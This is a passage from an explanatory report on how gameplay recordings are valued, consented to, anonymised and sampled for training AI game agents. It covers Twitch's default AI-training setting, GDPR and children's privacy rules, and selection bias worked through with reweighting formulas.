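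General Intuition's latest valuation comes to about $365 for each of Medal's 17 million monthly players. This isn't a price for data either. Investors bought about 3.5 per cent of a company that employs researchers and plans to sell models, and the valuation applies the price of that stake to the whole company. The valuation per player was about $135 at the previous round, although reports of both rounds put the number of players at more than 17 million. Player growth therefore can't explain most of the increase. Investors must have raised their expectations of what the company can do with the data.

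### Who should be paid

The studio, the player and the platform can each claim some of a gameplay clip's value, because the clip contains the studio's artwork and the player's decisions, and the platform recorded it. De Witte told GamesBeat that General Intuition's models predict people's actions "as opposed to the art or anything like that". That distinction favours the players' claim over the studios'. But the pictures matter even when a model doesn't generate them, because an agent can't learn when to jump without seeing the ledge. The studio has a stronger claim when a world model does generate pictures, and General Intuition built its Rocket League model with Epic Games as a partner.

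So far the money has mostly gone to companies. Origin Lab deals with publishers, and GamesBeat mentions no payment to players. UKTN reports that Worldmodeldata's licences let both developers and the gaming community earn money, but doesn't say how they divide it. De Witte said gamers are right to be upset because "AI has only taken from us". He was also worried that AI companies' demand for memory chips had made gaming computers and consoles more expensive.

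People who see data as labour argue that players should get a share because they do work the company would otherwise have to buy. The job listings support this argument, since Claru asks its paid recruits to "play normally" while its software records them, which is close to what Medal's users do for free. General Intuition also pays some players through Nerve, its data-collection platform, though GamesBeat doesn't report the rate. Payment could also improve the data, because a company can ask paid players for the games or situations it lacks.

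The usual argument against paying players is that one person's clips add very little. A model trained without them would probably be just as good. Medal's users also play for fun and get a useful program for free. If each clip lasts 30 seconds, the average player uploads about an hour and a half of video a year, which would earn $18 to $37 at contractor rates.

But small individual contributions can add up to a large total. Suppose the value of a dataset grows with the logarithm of the number of players, N:

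V(N) = k ln N

Here k is a constant that sets the scale. If one player leaves, the value falls by about k/N. Paying all N players that amount costs k in total, which is 1/ln N of the dataset's value, or only 6 per cent with 17 million players. Yet if all the players left together, the dataset would lose all its value. The reply is therefore a good description of a player who bargains alone, but not of players who bargain as a group.

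Nobody has shown that Medal's data follows this curve. In NitroGen's test on a roguelike game, an agent that learned from scratch improved by about 0.16 percentage points per extra hour between 60 and 120 hours, and by about 0.15 between 120 and 240, so additional play remained nearly as useful. VPT's labelling model, by contrast, hardly improved after 100 hours. Medal has far more data than either, so an extra hour of familiar play probably adds little, while a rare game or accident could be worth much more.

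A player whose style other people want to copy is in a stronger position. *New Sony Patent Discusses The Possibility Of AI That Grinds Games* (Parker, 2026) describes a Sony patent application, filed in 2022 and published in July 2026, for agents that learn from a person's play and then carry out tasks such as collecting money or fighting a boss. A user could also buy a famous player's data to create an agent. That player's data would have its own price, because the buyer wants that person's play rather than an average of millions.

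The passage Parker quotes provides only for the game system to "receive a payment" from the buyer. It includes no promise of a share for the recorded player, although the headlines describe the arrangement as a way for players to sell their data. Parker also points out that companies often patent ideas they never use.

### Doing without the players

The value of play data also depends on whether developers will keep needing it. Player-1, the October 2026 project that trained agents in sixteen purpose-built games, started with only 16.4 hours of human play. At $12 to $25 an hour, that would cost about $200 to $400. The real cost was higher, because Ouyang and colleagues selected most of their 6,044 short recordings, which covered 172 games, from larger public collections that other people had already paid for, including those made for VPT and *D2E*.

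Those few hours made a large difference. Ouyang and colleagues tested the smaller agent on 100 Minecraft tasks, with and without each part of its training:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Human recordings only | 17.67% |
| Practice only | 16.67% |
| Human recordings, then practice | 51.67% |

Without the recordings, the agent struggled to combine its controls, and practice didn't fix this within the training time allowed. A small set of human examples seems to have made the practice productive. Practising on more games also helped. With the same number of practice runs, agents that used all sixteen games completed 51.67 per cent of the tasks, compared with 39.33 per cent for agents that used two.

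On the full set of 300 tasks, practice raised the smaller agent's success in combat from 12.5 to 52.3 per cent, but in gathering resources only from 6.6 to 10.4 per cent. Five of the sixteen practice games were about combat and none was about gathering. Purpose-built games can replace many hours of recorded play, but someone has to build them to exercise the skills the agent needs.

*APPRENTICE* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used game-playing programs instead of recordings of human players. The researchers wrote a separate program for each of nine browser games, including Pac-Man and Temple Run 2. The programs read the positions of objects directly from the game. In Chrome Dino, for example, the program calculates the period in which a jump would clear the next cactus and presses the key in the middle of it.

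These programs succeeded in 93 per cent of their attempts, compared with 16 per cent for a large general-purpose model. Zhou and colleagues kept 1,125 successful runs, about eight hours of game time, and trained a small model to copy them using only the screen and the state of the controls. They then let the model play, and the program supplied the right action for each situation the model reached. This is much like DAgger, the method Ross and colleagues proposed for correcting mistakes made by a model trained through imitation, except that the expert is a program, so fatigue doesn't limit how many corrections it can supply.

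The small model succeeded in 4.7 per cent of attempts before this training, 43.3 per cent after copying the programs and 57.8 per cent after the corrections. The best of four much larger general-purpose models reached 18.1 per cent. All these agents started from models trained on large amounts of existing material, so even Apprentice depends on human data in a broader sense.

Apprentice also needs a lot of human work. The researchers examined failed runs and revised each program until it succeeded at least half the time on every task. They suggest that AI models could write the programs in future, which would remove much of this work. But the method still needs access to a game's internal state during training, and Zhou and colleagues haven't tested the agent on games it didn't train on.

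They also warn that copying a program with fixed rules may make an agent's behaviour less varied. At a fork where seven in ten people go left, such a program might send the agent left every time. This makes the program a poor substitute for records of how people play, though it doesn't matter if the aim is to finish the level. It is also hard to write an expert program for building a house that suits its village. If these methods spread, the price of ordinary shooting and driving footage will probably fall first, while developers may still pay for unusual situations, human judgements and evidence of how people differ.

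## Consent: agreements, default settings and the people who were never asked

A developer who hires people to play has to ask them first. Most of the players in the largest datasets weren't hired, and if they gave permission at all, it was by accepting a user agreement or leaving a default setting unchanged.

### What counts as consent

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, sets an influential standard for consent. Consent must be informed, specific, freely given and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. For gameplay data, this means that players should know a developer will train AI on their play, and should agree to that use in particular. They should be able to refuse without losing something else, and to change their minds later. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent.

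Few gameplay datasets come as close to this standard as the one described in *BEACON* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded 28 adults playing the shooter Valorant, to study whether software can recognise people by how they play. Before each session, participants agreed in writing to the recording of their mouse, keyboard, screen, network traffic and hardware details. The researchers warned them that the screen recording might catch private notifications or browser tabs, and discarded sessions on request when it did. Participants can still ask the researchers to remove all their sessions.

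Other cases fall further short. The table includes Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming site, where many people broadcast themselves playing games:

| Case | What people did | How they could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| BEACON, MineRL, PLAICraft, SIMA 2 | Agreed to a recording made for research | By not taking part |
| CICERO's opponents | Played on a site that told users it took part in AI research | The team asked afterwards about publishing their conversations |
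| Bleeding Edge | Accepted the licence agreement at first login | By not playing |
| Medal, Twitch | Left a setting switched on | By finding the setting |
| NitroGen | Posted videos in public | By not posting them |

A signed consent form doesn't guarantee a free choice. European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer, and the newly recorded players in Tencent's AceAction-5M were full-time staff.

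### Who reads the agreement

Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested how carefully people read terms in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018). They asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. The terms of service required users to give up their first-born child in exchange for access, and 98 per cent of the students missed this.

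People read even less during ordinary browsing. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

One or two readers in a thousand are too few to protect everyone else from bad terms by quietly taking their business elsewhere, as some economists had hoped careful readers would. But people who play games talk to each other, so one reader can alert thousands. Bardhan (2026), in *Sonic fans couldn't wait for Sega's new alternate-reality game*, reports that fans of Sonic the Hedgehog were looking forward to the game until they spotted an agreement about AI training.

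This kind of scrutiny works best before the data is collected. The Bleeding Edge recordings ended in 2022, and Microsoft's main paper about them came out in 2025, too late for players to avoid being recorded by quitting the game.

American courts generally hold users to terms they never read, as long as the company displayed the terms clearly enough and the user did something that signalled agreement. National Law Review's *ARBITRATION UNLOCKED* (2026) describes a case in which families accused the game platform Roblox of secretly recording children's online interactions. The court found that Roblox had given users conspicuous notice of its terms, and sent the dispute to private arbitration. The case wasn't about AI training, but a player who objects to training could also be sent to arbitration.

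### Gaming Copilot and Microsoft's denial

In 2025 Microsoft added Gaming Copilot to Windows 11 and turned it on by default. The AI assistant answers questions about the game someone is playing. Palumbo reports in *Microsoft Comments on Gaming Copilot AI Controversy* that a user of the gaming forum ResetEra accused it of taking screenshots of every game, sending them to Microsoft and training on them.

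Microsoft denied that it trained AI on the screenshots. It said Gaming Copilot takes them only while a player is actively using the assistant, to work out what is happening in the game. But Microsoft also said that it may train AI on players' text and voice conversations with the assistant, and that players can change this in the privacy settings.

The setting that players found was labelled "Model training on text", which fits Microsoft's account. The label doesn't prove that account, because players can find out whether a computer is sending screenshots but not what the company does with them. They have to trust the company on that or rely on a regulator with the power to inspect its systems.

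### Twitch switches training on for everyone

On 12 August 2026 Twitch announced a setting called "Training for Generative AI". It lets streamers stop Amazon from training generative models on their streams, past broadcasts, clips, chat, and the text and images on their channel pages. Twitch had already switched the training on for every account. 404 Media's *Twitch is Mining Peoples' Streams to Train Amazon's AI* reports that the announcement confirmed a week of rumours.

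Twitch hadn't emailed its users about the change. The streamer Zach Bussey found the switch, and a screenshot of it spread online. The Next Web's *Twitch will train Amazon’s AI on your streams* (2026) reports that Mary Kish, Twitch's head of community, explained on a livestream that not everyone reads their emails.

Viewers of that livestream also asked why Twitch didn't leave the setting off and let people opt in. Mike Minton, the chief product officer, answered, "If it was opt in, nobody would opt in." He acknowledged that the decision was very upsetting to the community, but said that almost every service has such training on by default and that Twitch was unusual in letting people opt out.

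Engadget's *How to stop Twitch from training AI on your streams* reports that within hours, nearly 14,000 people had upvoted a demand on Twitch's support forum to make the setting opt-in. Another thread had asked for the same thing in May. Between 3.2 and 6.9 million people stream on Twitch each month, so even if every voter was a streamer, they made up less than 0.5 per cent of the total. The vote is evidence that many people objected strongly, but it isn't evidence of what the rest thought, and most of them may not have known about the setting.

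It is still unclear whether Amazon had already trained on people's streams. At a public event in 2024, an interviewer asked Minton whether Amazon used Twitch to train AI models, and Minton replied, "Yeah, for sure." Two years later, Minton claimed not to know what Amazon had used. TechSpot (2026) treats the first answer as confirmation that the training had gone on for years. The answer does confirm some use, but Minton described the work at the time as prototyping and has never said which streams or models it involved.

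Opting out of AI training on Twitch doesn't undo past training. *Twitch AI Training Setting Is On by Default* (2026), an article by the streaming software company LiveReacting, quotes Twitch's help page, which promises only to keep a streamer's content out of "future training". Some users also reported that the training setting turned back on after they had switched it off.

The promise also covers only Amazon models whose purpose is to generate or synthesise text, audio, images or video. A world model that generates gameplay video would fit that description. A policy that maps screen images to key presses might not, so opting out may not prevent behaviour cloning from a streamer's streams. Twitch's example of the training is that a streamer's voice could help improve captions on Twitch and elsewhere at Amazon.

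### The lawsuit against Twitch

On 20 August Warren Pandiscia, a Connecticut streamer with more than 900 followers, sued Twitch and Amazon on behalf of streamers across the United States. The case depends heavily on changes Twitch made to its terms of service on the day it announced the setting. The old terms let Twitch use streamers' content "in connection with monetizing the Twitch Services". *Twitch rewrote its licence terms the day it revealed AI training* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new terms instead let Twitch use the content in connection with the business of Twitch "and/or its affiliates". Pandiscia's lawyers argue that Twitch wouldn't have needed the change if the old terms already allowed Amazon to train on the content.

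That argument is weaker than it looks, because companies also broaden their terms to remove doubt about rights they think they already have. LiveReacting points out that the terms still don't mention AI and that Twitch has not linked the change to the training.

The privacy notice may be a bigger problem for Twitch. On the same day, Twitch added generative AI development to the notice's list of uses for personal information. In both the old and new versions, Twitch promised not to weaken protection for information it had already collected unless the people affected agreed. If Amazon trained on older streams without asking, Twitch may have broken that promise.

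The lawyers haven't shown which streams, if any, Amazon used. According to PPC Land's *twitch and amazon sued over 2 years of undisclosed ai training* (2026), they allege "on information and belief" that Twitch material helped train Nova Reel, Amazon's video generator. The phrase means they believe the claim but can't yet prove it. Neither company had responded to the complaint when PPC Land wrote about it.

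### What companies can say for their defaults

One reason companies leave such settings on is that some AI functions only work if they cover everyone. Twitch transcribes nearly all the speech on its site, partly to help with moderation, and argues that switching off its safety functions for one person would make everyone else less safe. This is a good argument for running AI on every stream, but not for Amazon using the same streams to train new models.

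A better argument for training is that the benefits are shared. If streamers' voices improve captions, people who refused to contribute get the better captions too. Each streamer then has little reason to opt in, even if everyone would be better off if they all did. Minton also suspects that other AI developers already train on public streams without permission, so a refusal on Twitch may achieve little.

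A default setting doesn't show what people want. Suppose 5 per cent of streamers would gladly contribute, 25 per cent would object and 70 per cent never open their settings. An opt-in setting would yield data from 5 per cent of streamers and an opt-out setting from 75 per cent. The difference is the 70 per cent who haven't expressed a view.

Companies could instead require everyone to choose. Twitch, for example, could ask every streamer at their next login. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed. When they had to opt out, 82 per cent stayed in, and when they had to choose with no default, 79 per cent agreed. Streamers may feel very differently about AI training than about organ donation, but the experiment shows that a low opt-in rate doesn't mean that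 few people would agree if asked directly.

More than 18,000 people agreed to let PLAICraft record them, including their voices, so "nobody would opt in" is also too strong. However, they got to play Minecraft in return and the recordings were for university research, while Minton was talking about a request that offers streamers no obvious benefit.

Defaults also vary with who will use the data. According to YouTube's *Your content & third-party training*, outside AI companies may train on a creator's videos only if the creator turns this setting on and picks the companies to allow. But Google, which owns YouTube, trains its own models on some of the site's videos and offers creators no way to opt out, as Engadget notes.

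### Opponents, viewers and other voices

A recording of one player often includes other people. A Medal user can allow training on a clip that also shows an opponent's mistakes or contains a friend's voice, and neither the opponent nor the friend has to agree. Other people's voices also remain in some of PLAICraft's audio.

On Twitch, the channel owner's setting determines whether Amazon can train on messages in that channel's chat, whatever the viewers who wrote them chose for their own channels. Pandiscia's lawyers argue that Twitch therefore has no way to get consent from everyone in a conversation.

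Requiring every player's consent takes effort and also reduces the amount of usable data. If each player in a ten-player match agrees with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so a developer loses almost two-thirds of the matches. If only half the players agree, fewer than one match in a thousand is usable.

This makes a licence agreement attractive to developers. Everyone in a Bleeding Edge match had accepted the same terms, so Microsoft could use the match without asking each player. A developer who asks people individually could keep matches in which some players refuse by removing those players' views, inputs and voices. Their characters would still appear on other players' screens, though, and the developer would need to decide whether that counts as using their play.

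### Pokémon Go and purposes that change

In Pokémon Go, players walk around real places to find virtual creatures. Its developer, Niantic, gave in-game rewards to players who filmed landmarks with their phones, which it called scanning. In November 2024 Niantic announced that it was using scans to build a "large geospatial model", an AI system meant to understand physical places. It had scans of about 10 million locations and was receiving about a million new scans each week. Niantic suggested uses beyond games, including robotics. In 2025 it sold its games business to Scopely and continued the mapping work as Niantic Spatial.

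Niantic pointed out that scanning was optional and that walking around and playing didn't train the model. Its players had more choice than Bleeding Edge's, because they had to visit a place, start a recording and send it in. But someone who agreed to film a statue for a reward in 2021 could hardly have known that the video might help a robot find its way.

Under the GDPR, a company that wants to use personal data for a new purpose without asking again must normally check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. It has to consider how closely the two are connected, what people would expect, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect them. If a match was saved so that players could watch it again, studying it to balance the game is a fairly similar purpose. Training a commercial robot on it is much less similar, but a broad phrase in the agreement, such as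 "improving our services", could seem to cover all three uses.

### Deleting a recording after training

An objection can keep a clip out of the first training run if it comes early enough, or out of the next model if it comes later. But deleting a clip doesn't change a model already trained on it, and a company may finish training before a creator objects. Rasin, a law student writing about copyright, therefore calls opt-out schemes "an empty promise", which slightly overstates the problem. Medal's promise to remove past data goes further than Twitch's.

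Pandiscia's lawyers raise the same problem as a matter of contract. A streamer who deletes a video ends Twitch's licence to it, with some exceptions that don't include AI training. The lawyers argue that the right to end the licence means little once a model has learned from the video.

Retraining without the deleted material would solve the problem, but it can take a great deal of computation. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to reduce it. The developer splits the data into S parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. If all of one player's recordings are in the same part, removing that player means retraining only one model, which takes about 1/S of the computation, or 5 per cent with 20 parts. But each model then learns from only a twentieth of the data, which can make the combined system less accurate.

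Regulators can also order a company to delete the model itself. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused WW, formerly Weight Watchers, of collecting children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent. The settlement required WW to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. Such orders apply to data collected unlawfully, so they don't help a player who agreed to the recording and later regretted it.

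Public datasets are harder to control. Singh and colleagues can remove a participant's data from the official version of BEACON, but they can't erase copies that other people have already downloaded.

### Recognising players by how they play

Companies often promise to remove players' names, but software can still recognise some people by how they play.

Singh and colleagues tested this on BEACON's 28 players, using 102.5 hours of play from 79 sessions. They adapted software that was originally designed to work out which websites people visit from their encrypted internet traffic. For each sample, it had to pick the right player from the 28, so guessing would be right 3.6 per cent of the time. These are the best results for each type of input:

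| Input | Length of sample | Correct player |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | 45 seconds | 36.2% |
| Mouse only | 10 seconds | 63.2% |
| Mouse and keyboard | 60 seconds | 70.8% |

Mouse movements identified people better than key presses, probably because many players press the same few keys while each person aims in their own way. Some of the accuracy may come from equipment rather than habits, since players choose their own mouse sensitivity and some played on their own computers at home. The players also averaged fewer than three sessions each, so the software may often have compared play from the same day.

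Finding one person among millions is much harder. In the best test, the software could be set to reject the right player 4.3 per cent of the time and accept the wrong one equally often. At that rate, a search through a million players would produce about 43,000 false matches. A minute of mouse movement can therefore narrow a search, but on this evidence it can't identify one player in a large online game.

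Longer records are more revealing. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2021), McIlroy-Young and colleagues describe a system that identifies chess players from their moves. Given 100 games by an unnamed player, it picked the right person from thousands of candidates 98 per cent of the time. It was still right 86 per cent of the time without the first 15 moves of each game, so it was not relying only on players' habit of repeating the same openings.

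Movement in virtual reality can identify people even faster. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023), by Vivek Nair and colleagues, used head and hand movements from 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a game in which people slice blocks in time to music. Software trained on five minutes of each person's play identified the right player from 100 seconds of new movement 94 per cent of the time.

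All these methods need a named sample to compare with the anonymous one. Lichess publishes usernames with its chess games, and streamers post many hours of play under their own names. Someone could use those records to identify the same people in a dataset without names. Matching mouse or controller inputs would be harder, because a stream usually shows only their effects on the screen.

Anonymity can also conflict with the right to withdraw. If nobody can tell whose recording is whose, nobody can remove one person's recordings on request. Singh and colleagues keep a private key that links participants' real names to the codes in BEACON, so that people can still withdraw. Under the GDPR, the recordings are still personal data for anyone who holds that key. Data is anonymous in European law only if nobody could identify the person by means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the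 cost and time involved. As software gets better at recognising players, data that once met this test may no longer do so.

### Training without consent in Europe

A European company can train on personal data without consent by relying on "legitimate interests". The interest must be real and lawful, the data use must be necessary for it, and people's rights and freedoms must not outweigh it, especially if those people are children. People also have a right to object. An opt-out switch can therefore be part of a lawful arrangement, even though not opting out doesn't count as consent.

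Each condition is open to argument when applied to gameplay. Training an agent is an obvious commercial interest, but it is less clear that the developer needs a particular person's play when it could hire players or use bots, as General Intuition did for its Rocket League model. The balance also depends on what players expect. Someone who saves a clip to show friends may be surprised that it trains robots, while someone who joins a research server will not be.

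Regulators have allowed some training of this kind. In 2024 Meta paused a plan to train on the posts of users who hadn't opted out, and regulators later let it resume, The Next Web notes. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted guidelines on data collection for AI training. PPC Land reports that the board thinks consent will rarely work as a legal basis at that scale, and that posting something on an open web page isn't consent to its use for training. If so, a developer who collects European players' videos the way NitroGen did can't treat posting as consent, and would have to meet the legitimate-interests test or find another legal basis.

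In April 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Austria's data protection authority about the game publisher Ubisoft's collection of player data. It acted for a player of Far Cry Primal, a single-player game with no online features, who found that the game had contacted outside servers 150 times in ten minutes. Ubisoft said that it checks whether players own the game, but noyb replied that Steam, the store that sold it, had already done so. The group argued that the data collection wasn't necessary, so Ubisoft needed consent. The complaint isn't about AI, but if its argument is right, a publisher would need a better reason than convenience to collect telemetry from such games, whatever it later did with the data.

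### Children

Many players are children, who are less able to judge what an agreement means and often can't legally accept one. PLAICraft asked guardians to consent for children, and BEACON recorded only adults. Both safeguards are much harder to apply to public videos, because a clip of a match seldom shows how old the players were.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule requires companies to get a parent's verified consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to companies that know a user is under 13. The FTC updated the rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need a parent's separate consent before passing a child's information to third parties, unless the service can't work without sharing it. The FTC specified that this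 exception doesn't cover training AI. A game company therefore can't make a child's access to the game depend on a parent letting an outside laboratory train on the child's data.

The rule leaves two large gaps. The separate consent applies when a company shares data with someone else, so a studio that trains its own models may need only the parent's general consent, as long as it has told the parent about the training. The rule also covers only children under 13, so it doesn't protect a fourteen-year-old who clicks through a game's licence.

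## Which people are recorded, and whom they represent

Age limits like BEACON's protect children, but they also change who ends up in a dataset. According to the Entertainment Software Association's *Essential Facts About the U.S. Video Game Industry* (2026), 84 per cent of American children aged 5 to 17 play video games every week, compared with 63 per cent of adults. A dataset of adults can therefore suffer from selection bias, meaning that the method of collection makes the people recorded differ from the people a model should represent. Consent rules are one cause, but the choice of game, the recording equipment and the filters that developers apply afterwards probably matter more.

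### Who plays

The association, which represents game companies, counts as a player anyone who plays for at least an hour a week on any device. By that definition, 212.3 million Americans play, or 67 per cent of people aged 5 to 90. Of these players, 53 per cent are male and 46 per cent female. AFP's *US gamers getting older as industry reports growth* gives their average age as 37, up from 29 about two decades ago. Playing becomes less common with age, but half of Americans aged 62 to 80 play every week.

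The survey's definition is broad enough to count someone who plays word puzzles on a phone for ten minutes a day the same as someone who plays Counter-Strike for thirty hours a week. Many people who play don't think of themselves as gamers. In Pew Research Center's *Gaming and Gamers* (2015), 49 per cent of American adults said they ever played, with equal numbers of men and women, but only 10 per cent called themselves gamers, and men were twice as likely as women to do so. A recruitment notice asking for "gamers" may therefore attract a smaller and more male group than the surveys describe.

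The ratio of male to female players differs by country. The Entertainment Software Association's *A Global Perspective on Video Games* describes a survey of 24,216 players aged 16 and over in 21 countries, using the same one-hour definition. Overall, 51 per cent were male and 48 per cent female, but women made up 57 per cent of players in Brazil and 58 per cent in South Africa, according to Scoop's *Global Report*. MWN Lifestyle quotes the association's president as saying that women outnumber men in ten of the countries.

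The survey's worldwide averages may give too much weight to small countries. The sample included 1,501 players in China and 1,016 in Sweden, and the published method lists no adjustment for the size of each country. Without that adjustment, Sweden counts for about two-thirds as much as China.

Some people play far more than others, though, and can supply more of the hours in a training set. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) covers about 6,100 people who reported in 2025 what they had done the day before. Men averaged 48 minutes a day on games and leisure computer use, and women averaged 28. People aged 15 to 19 averaged 92 minutes, nearly six times as much as people aged 55 to 64. If there were equal numbers of men and women, men would account for about 63 per cent of this time.

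That figure is only a rough guide to video games, because the category includes board games and social media. An industry analysis, reported in PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time*, attributes 24 of the average 37 minutes to games. Men don't play more in every game. In *Who Plays, How Much, and Why?* (2008), Dmitri Williams, Nick Yee and Scott Caplan combined a survey of 7,000 players of the online game EverQuest II with the operator's own records. Only about a fifth of the players were women, but they played more hours a week than the men.

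### How genre and device change the mix

A nearly balanced population of players can still produce an unbalanced dataset, because men and women tend to play different games. These are the shares of American players who regularly play some of the main genres, from the Entertainment Software Association's 2026 survey:

| Genre | Male players | Female players | Players aged 62 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
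| Shooter | 50% | 23% | 9% |
| Action | 53% | 32% | 10% |
| Role-playing | 42% | 24% | 7% |
| Strategy | 39% | 22% | 12% |
| Simulation | 29% | 34% | 12% |
| Puzzle | 49% | 71% | 74% |

About 71 per cent of regular shooter players are male, based on the shooter figures and the overall gender split of 53 to 46. For puzzle games, the share is 44 per cent.

The gap between men and women is much wider among people's favourite games. Nick Yee's *Beyond 50/50* (2017) used answers from more than 270,000 people who took an online quiz about why they play. Women made up 20 per cent of fans of action role-playing games, 18 per cent of fans of sandbox games such as Minecraft, and 7 per cent of fans of first-person shooters. These people chose to take the quiz, and the results are nine years old, so the exact percentages may not hold for players today. They are still relevant to recorded data, because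 the people who record the most hours of a game are more likely to be its fans than its occasional players.

Most of the datasets described so far come from genres that a minority of players choose. According to S&P Global (2026), 65 per cent of British consumers play video games. Fewer than a quarter of those players play real-time strategy games, the genre of StarCraft II, and fewer than a quarter play sandbox games. Puzzle games are the most popular genre in the American survey, but Wang and colleagues included none among the 21 games they recorded for GameHorizon. They wanted big-budget games with complex worlds, which is a sensible choice for training an agent but leaves out much of what older players and women play.

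Recording equipment narrows the group further. Most of these datasets depend on a keyboard, mouse or gamepad, while 80 per cent of American players use a phone or tablet. PocketGamer.biz's *Mobile dominates US gaming as weekly player base reaches 212 million* reports that puzzle games lead on mobile devices, while console players favour action games and shooters. In Britain, Ofcom's *Online Nation Report 2025* (2025) found that men spend 38 minutes a day online on a computer, and its figures for women work out at about 23 minutes. Someone who plays only on a phone will not appear in a dataset of key presses. Lichess is an exception because people can play chess on it using a phone.

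### From players to a training set

In PLAICraft, He and colleagues describe the remaining filters in unusual detail. They let anyone with a suitable computer join, whatever their skill. But sign-ups surged when their publicity reached a particular school or a group on the chat service Discord, so some participants probably knew each other and played in similar ways. People far from the project's servers could take part but might have found the game slow to respond.

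The five-hour minimum then cut the number of participants from 18,117 to 232. It probably removed beginners in particular, because most of the students who took part for course credit were new to Minecraft and didn't play for long. He and colleagues also discarded microphone speech that wasn't in English, so a Spanish speaker who met the five-hour minimum can appear in the data as a silent player.

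Even before this cut, a few people dominated the recordings. The 232 people supplied about 42 per cent of the 13,300 hours, an average of 24 hours each. The other 17,885 averaged 26 minutes. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish shows how much this reduces the variety of people in the data. If person i contributes a weight wᵢ, here their hours of play, the effective number of people is

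n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

For learning how people differ, the 18,117 participants in PLAICraft's full collection are equivalent to at most about 1,300 people who all played for the same time. The number would be lower if playing time varied within either of the two groups.

The other cases have filters of their own:

| Recordings | People | Skill or quality filter | Players' age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
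| StarCraft II, for AlphaStar | Not given; 971,000 replays | Top 22% by rating, then strong players' wins | Not reported |
| Lichess, for Maia | Not given; 12 million games per model | Nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900 | Not reported |
| PLAICraft | 18,117 recorded, 232 released | At least five hours of play | Reported by players |
| webDiplomacy, for CICERO | Not given; 125,261 games | Turns with likely lies left out of one model's training | Not reported |
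| SIMA 2 | Not given | Good examples chosen for added reasoning | Not reported |
| Bleeding Edge | Not given; about 500,000 recordings | Inactive players removed | Not reported |
| NitroGen | 818 video creators | Using the controls at least half the time | Not reported |
| Medal | More than 17 million users a month | Clips that a player or the software saved | Not reported |
| GameHorizon | 100 | Experienced players only | Not reported |

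Anonymity explains some of the gaps in the last column, and a platform may never have asked for a player's age or sex. GameHorizon recruited its players directly, so it could have collected these details. PLAICraft charts hours of play by age group and gender, which is more useful than a count of people because a model learns more from someone who played longer.

NitroGen's 818 creators supplied about 87 hours of video each. They are unusual players because they make videos for an audience. *NitroGen* doesn't discuss who they are.

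Long recordings of the same people add less than their length suggests, because people have habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 players each pass a fork in a path 50 times. This gives 5,000 choices. Let ρ be the correlation between two choices by the same person, m the number of choices each person makes and n the total number of choices. The effective number of independent choices is

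n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, each person's choices are independent of one another, and all 5,000 count in full. If ρ is 1, everyone always repeats their first choice, so the data is only as informative as 100 independent choices. At ρ = 0.3, it is as informative as about 318. A developer who wants to know how people differ should therefore record more people before recording the same people for longer.

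### What reweighting can and can't repair

A developer who knows who played can make an underrepresented group count for more. The numbers in this example are invented. A dataset has 1,000 players, of whom 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B, but the population it should represent is half A and half B. At the fork, 80 per cent of group A go left, compared with 30 per cent of group B. In the dataset as a whole, 70 per cent go left:

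0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

In the population the figure is 55 per cent:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

To correct this, the developer gives each player a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the dataset. Group A's weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and group B's is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In behaviour cloning, the developer can multiply each player's part of the training sum by that player's weight. The clone then goes left 55 per cent of the time instead of 70.

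The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on 200 people. Kish's formula gives

n_eff = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

The weighted dataset is about as informative as a balanced random sample of 640 people, so the developer has in effect lost 36 per cent of it. When the target is an equal split between two groups, the share that remains is 4s(1 − s), where s is group A's share of the dataset. If group A made up 98 per cent of the 1,000 players, the weighted dataset would be about as informative as a balanced random sample of 78 people.

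If group B is missing altogether, its weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined, so weighting cannot show what those people do. The developer could assume that group B behaves like group A, but has no recordings of group B to test this.

Weighting can also fail when a few members of a group are present, because it treats them as typical of the rest. Women who play a competitive shooter at a high level may have more in common with the men they play against than with women who prefer puzzles, so giving them more weight might hardly change the agent. Developers also need to know which group each player belongs to, so they can't weight most of the datasets in the table by age or sex.

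### When the difference matters

Selection bias does little harm if the missing people would have behaved like the recorded ones. In the fork example, group A's share is 30 percentage points too high and the groups' behaviour differs by 50 points, so the error is 0.3 × 50, or 15 points. Suppose the task is to steer round a rock, and 99 per cent of group A and 98 per cent of group B manage it. The dataset is just as unbalanced, but the error is only 0.3 points. Selection bias also matters less for an agent built to win, like AlphaStar, than for a model of how people usually play.

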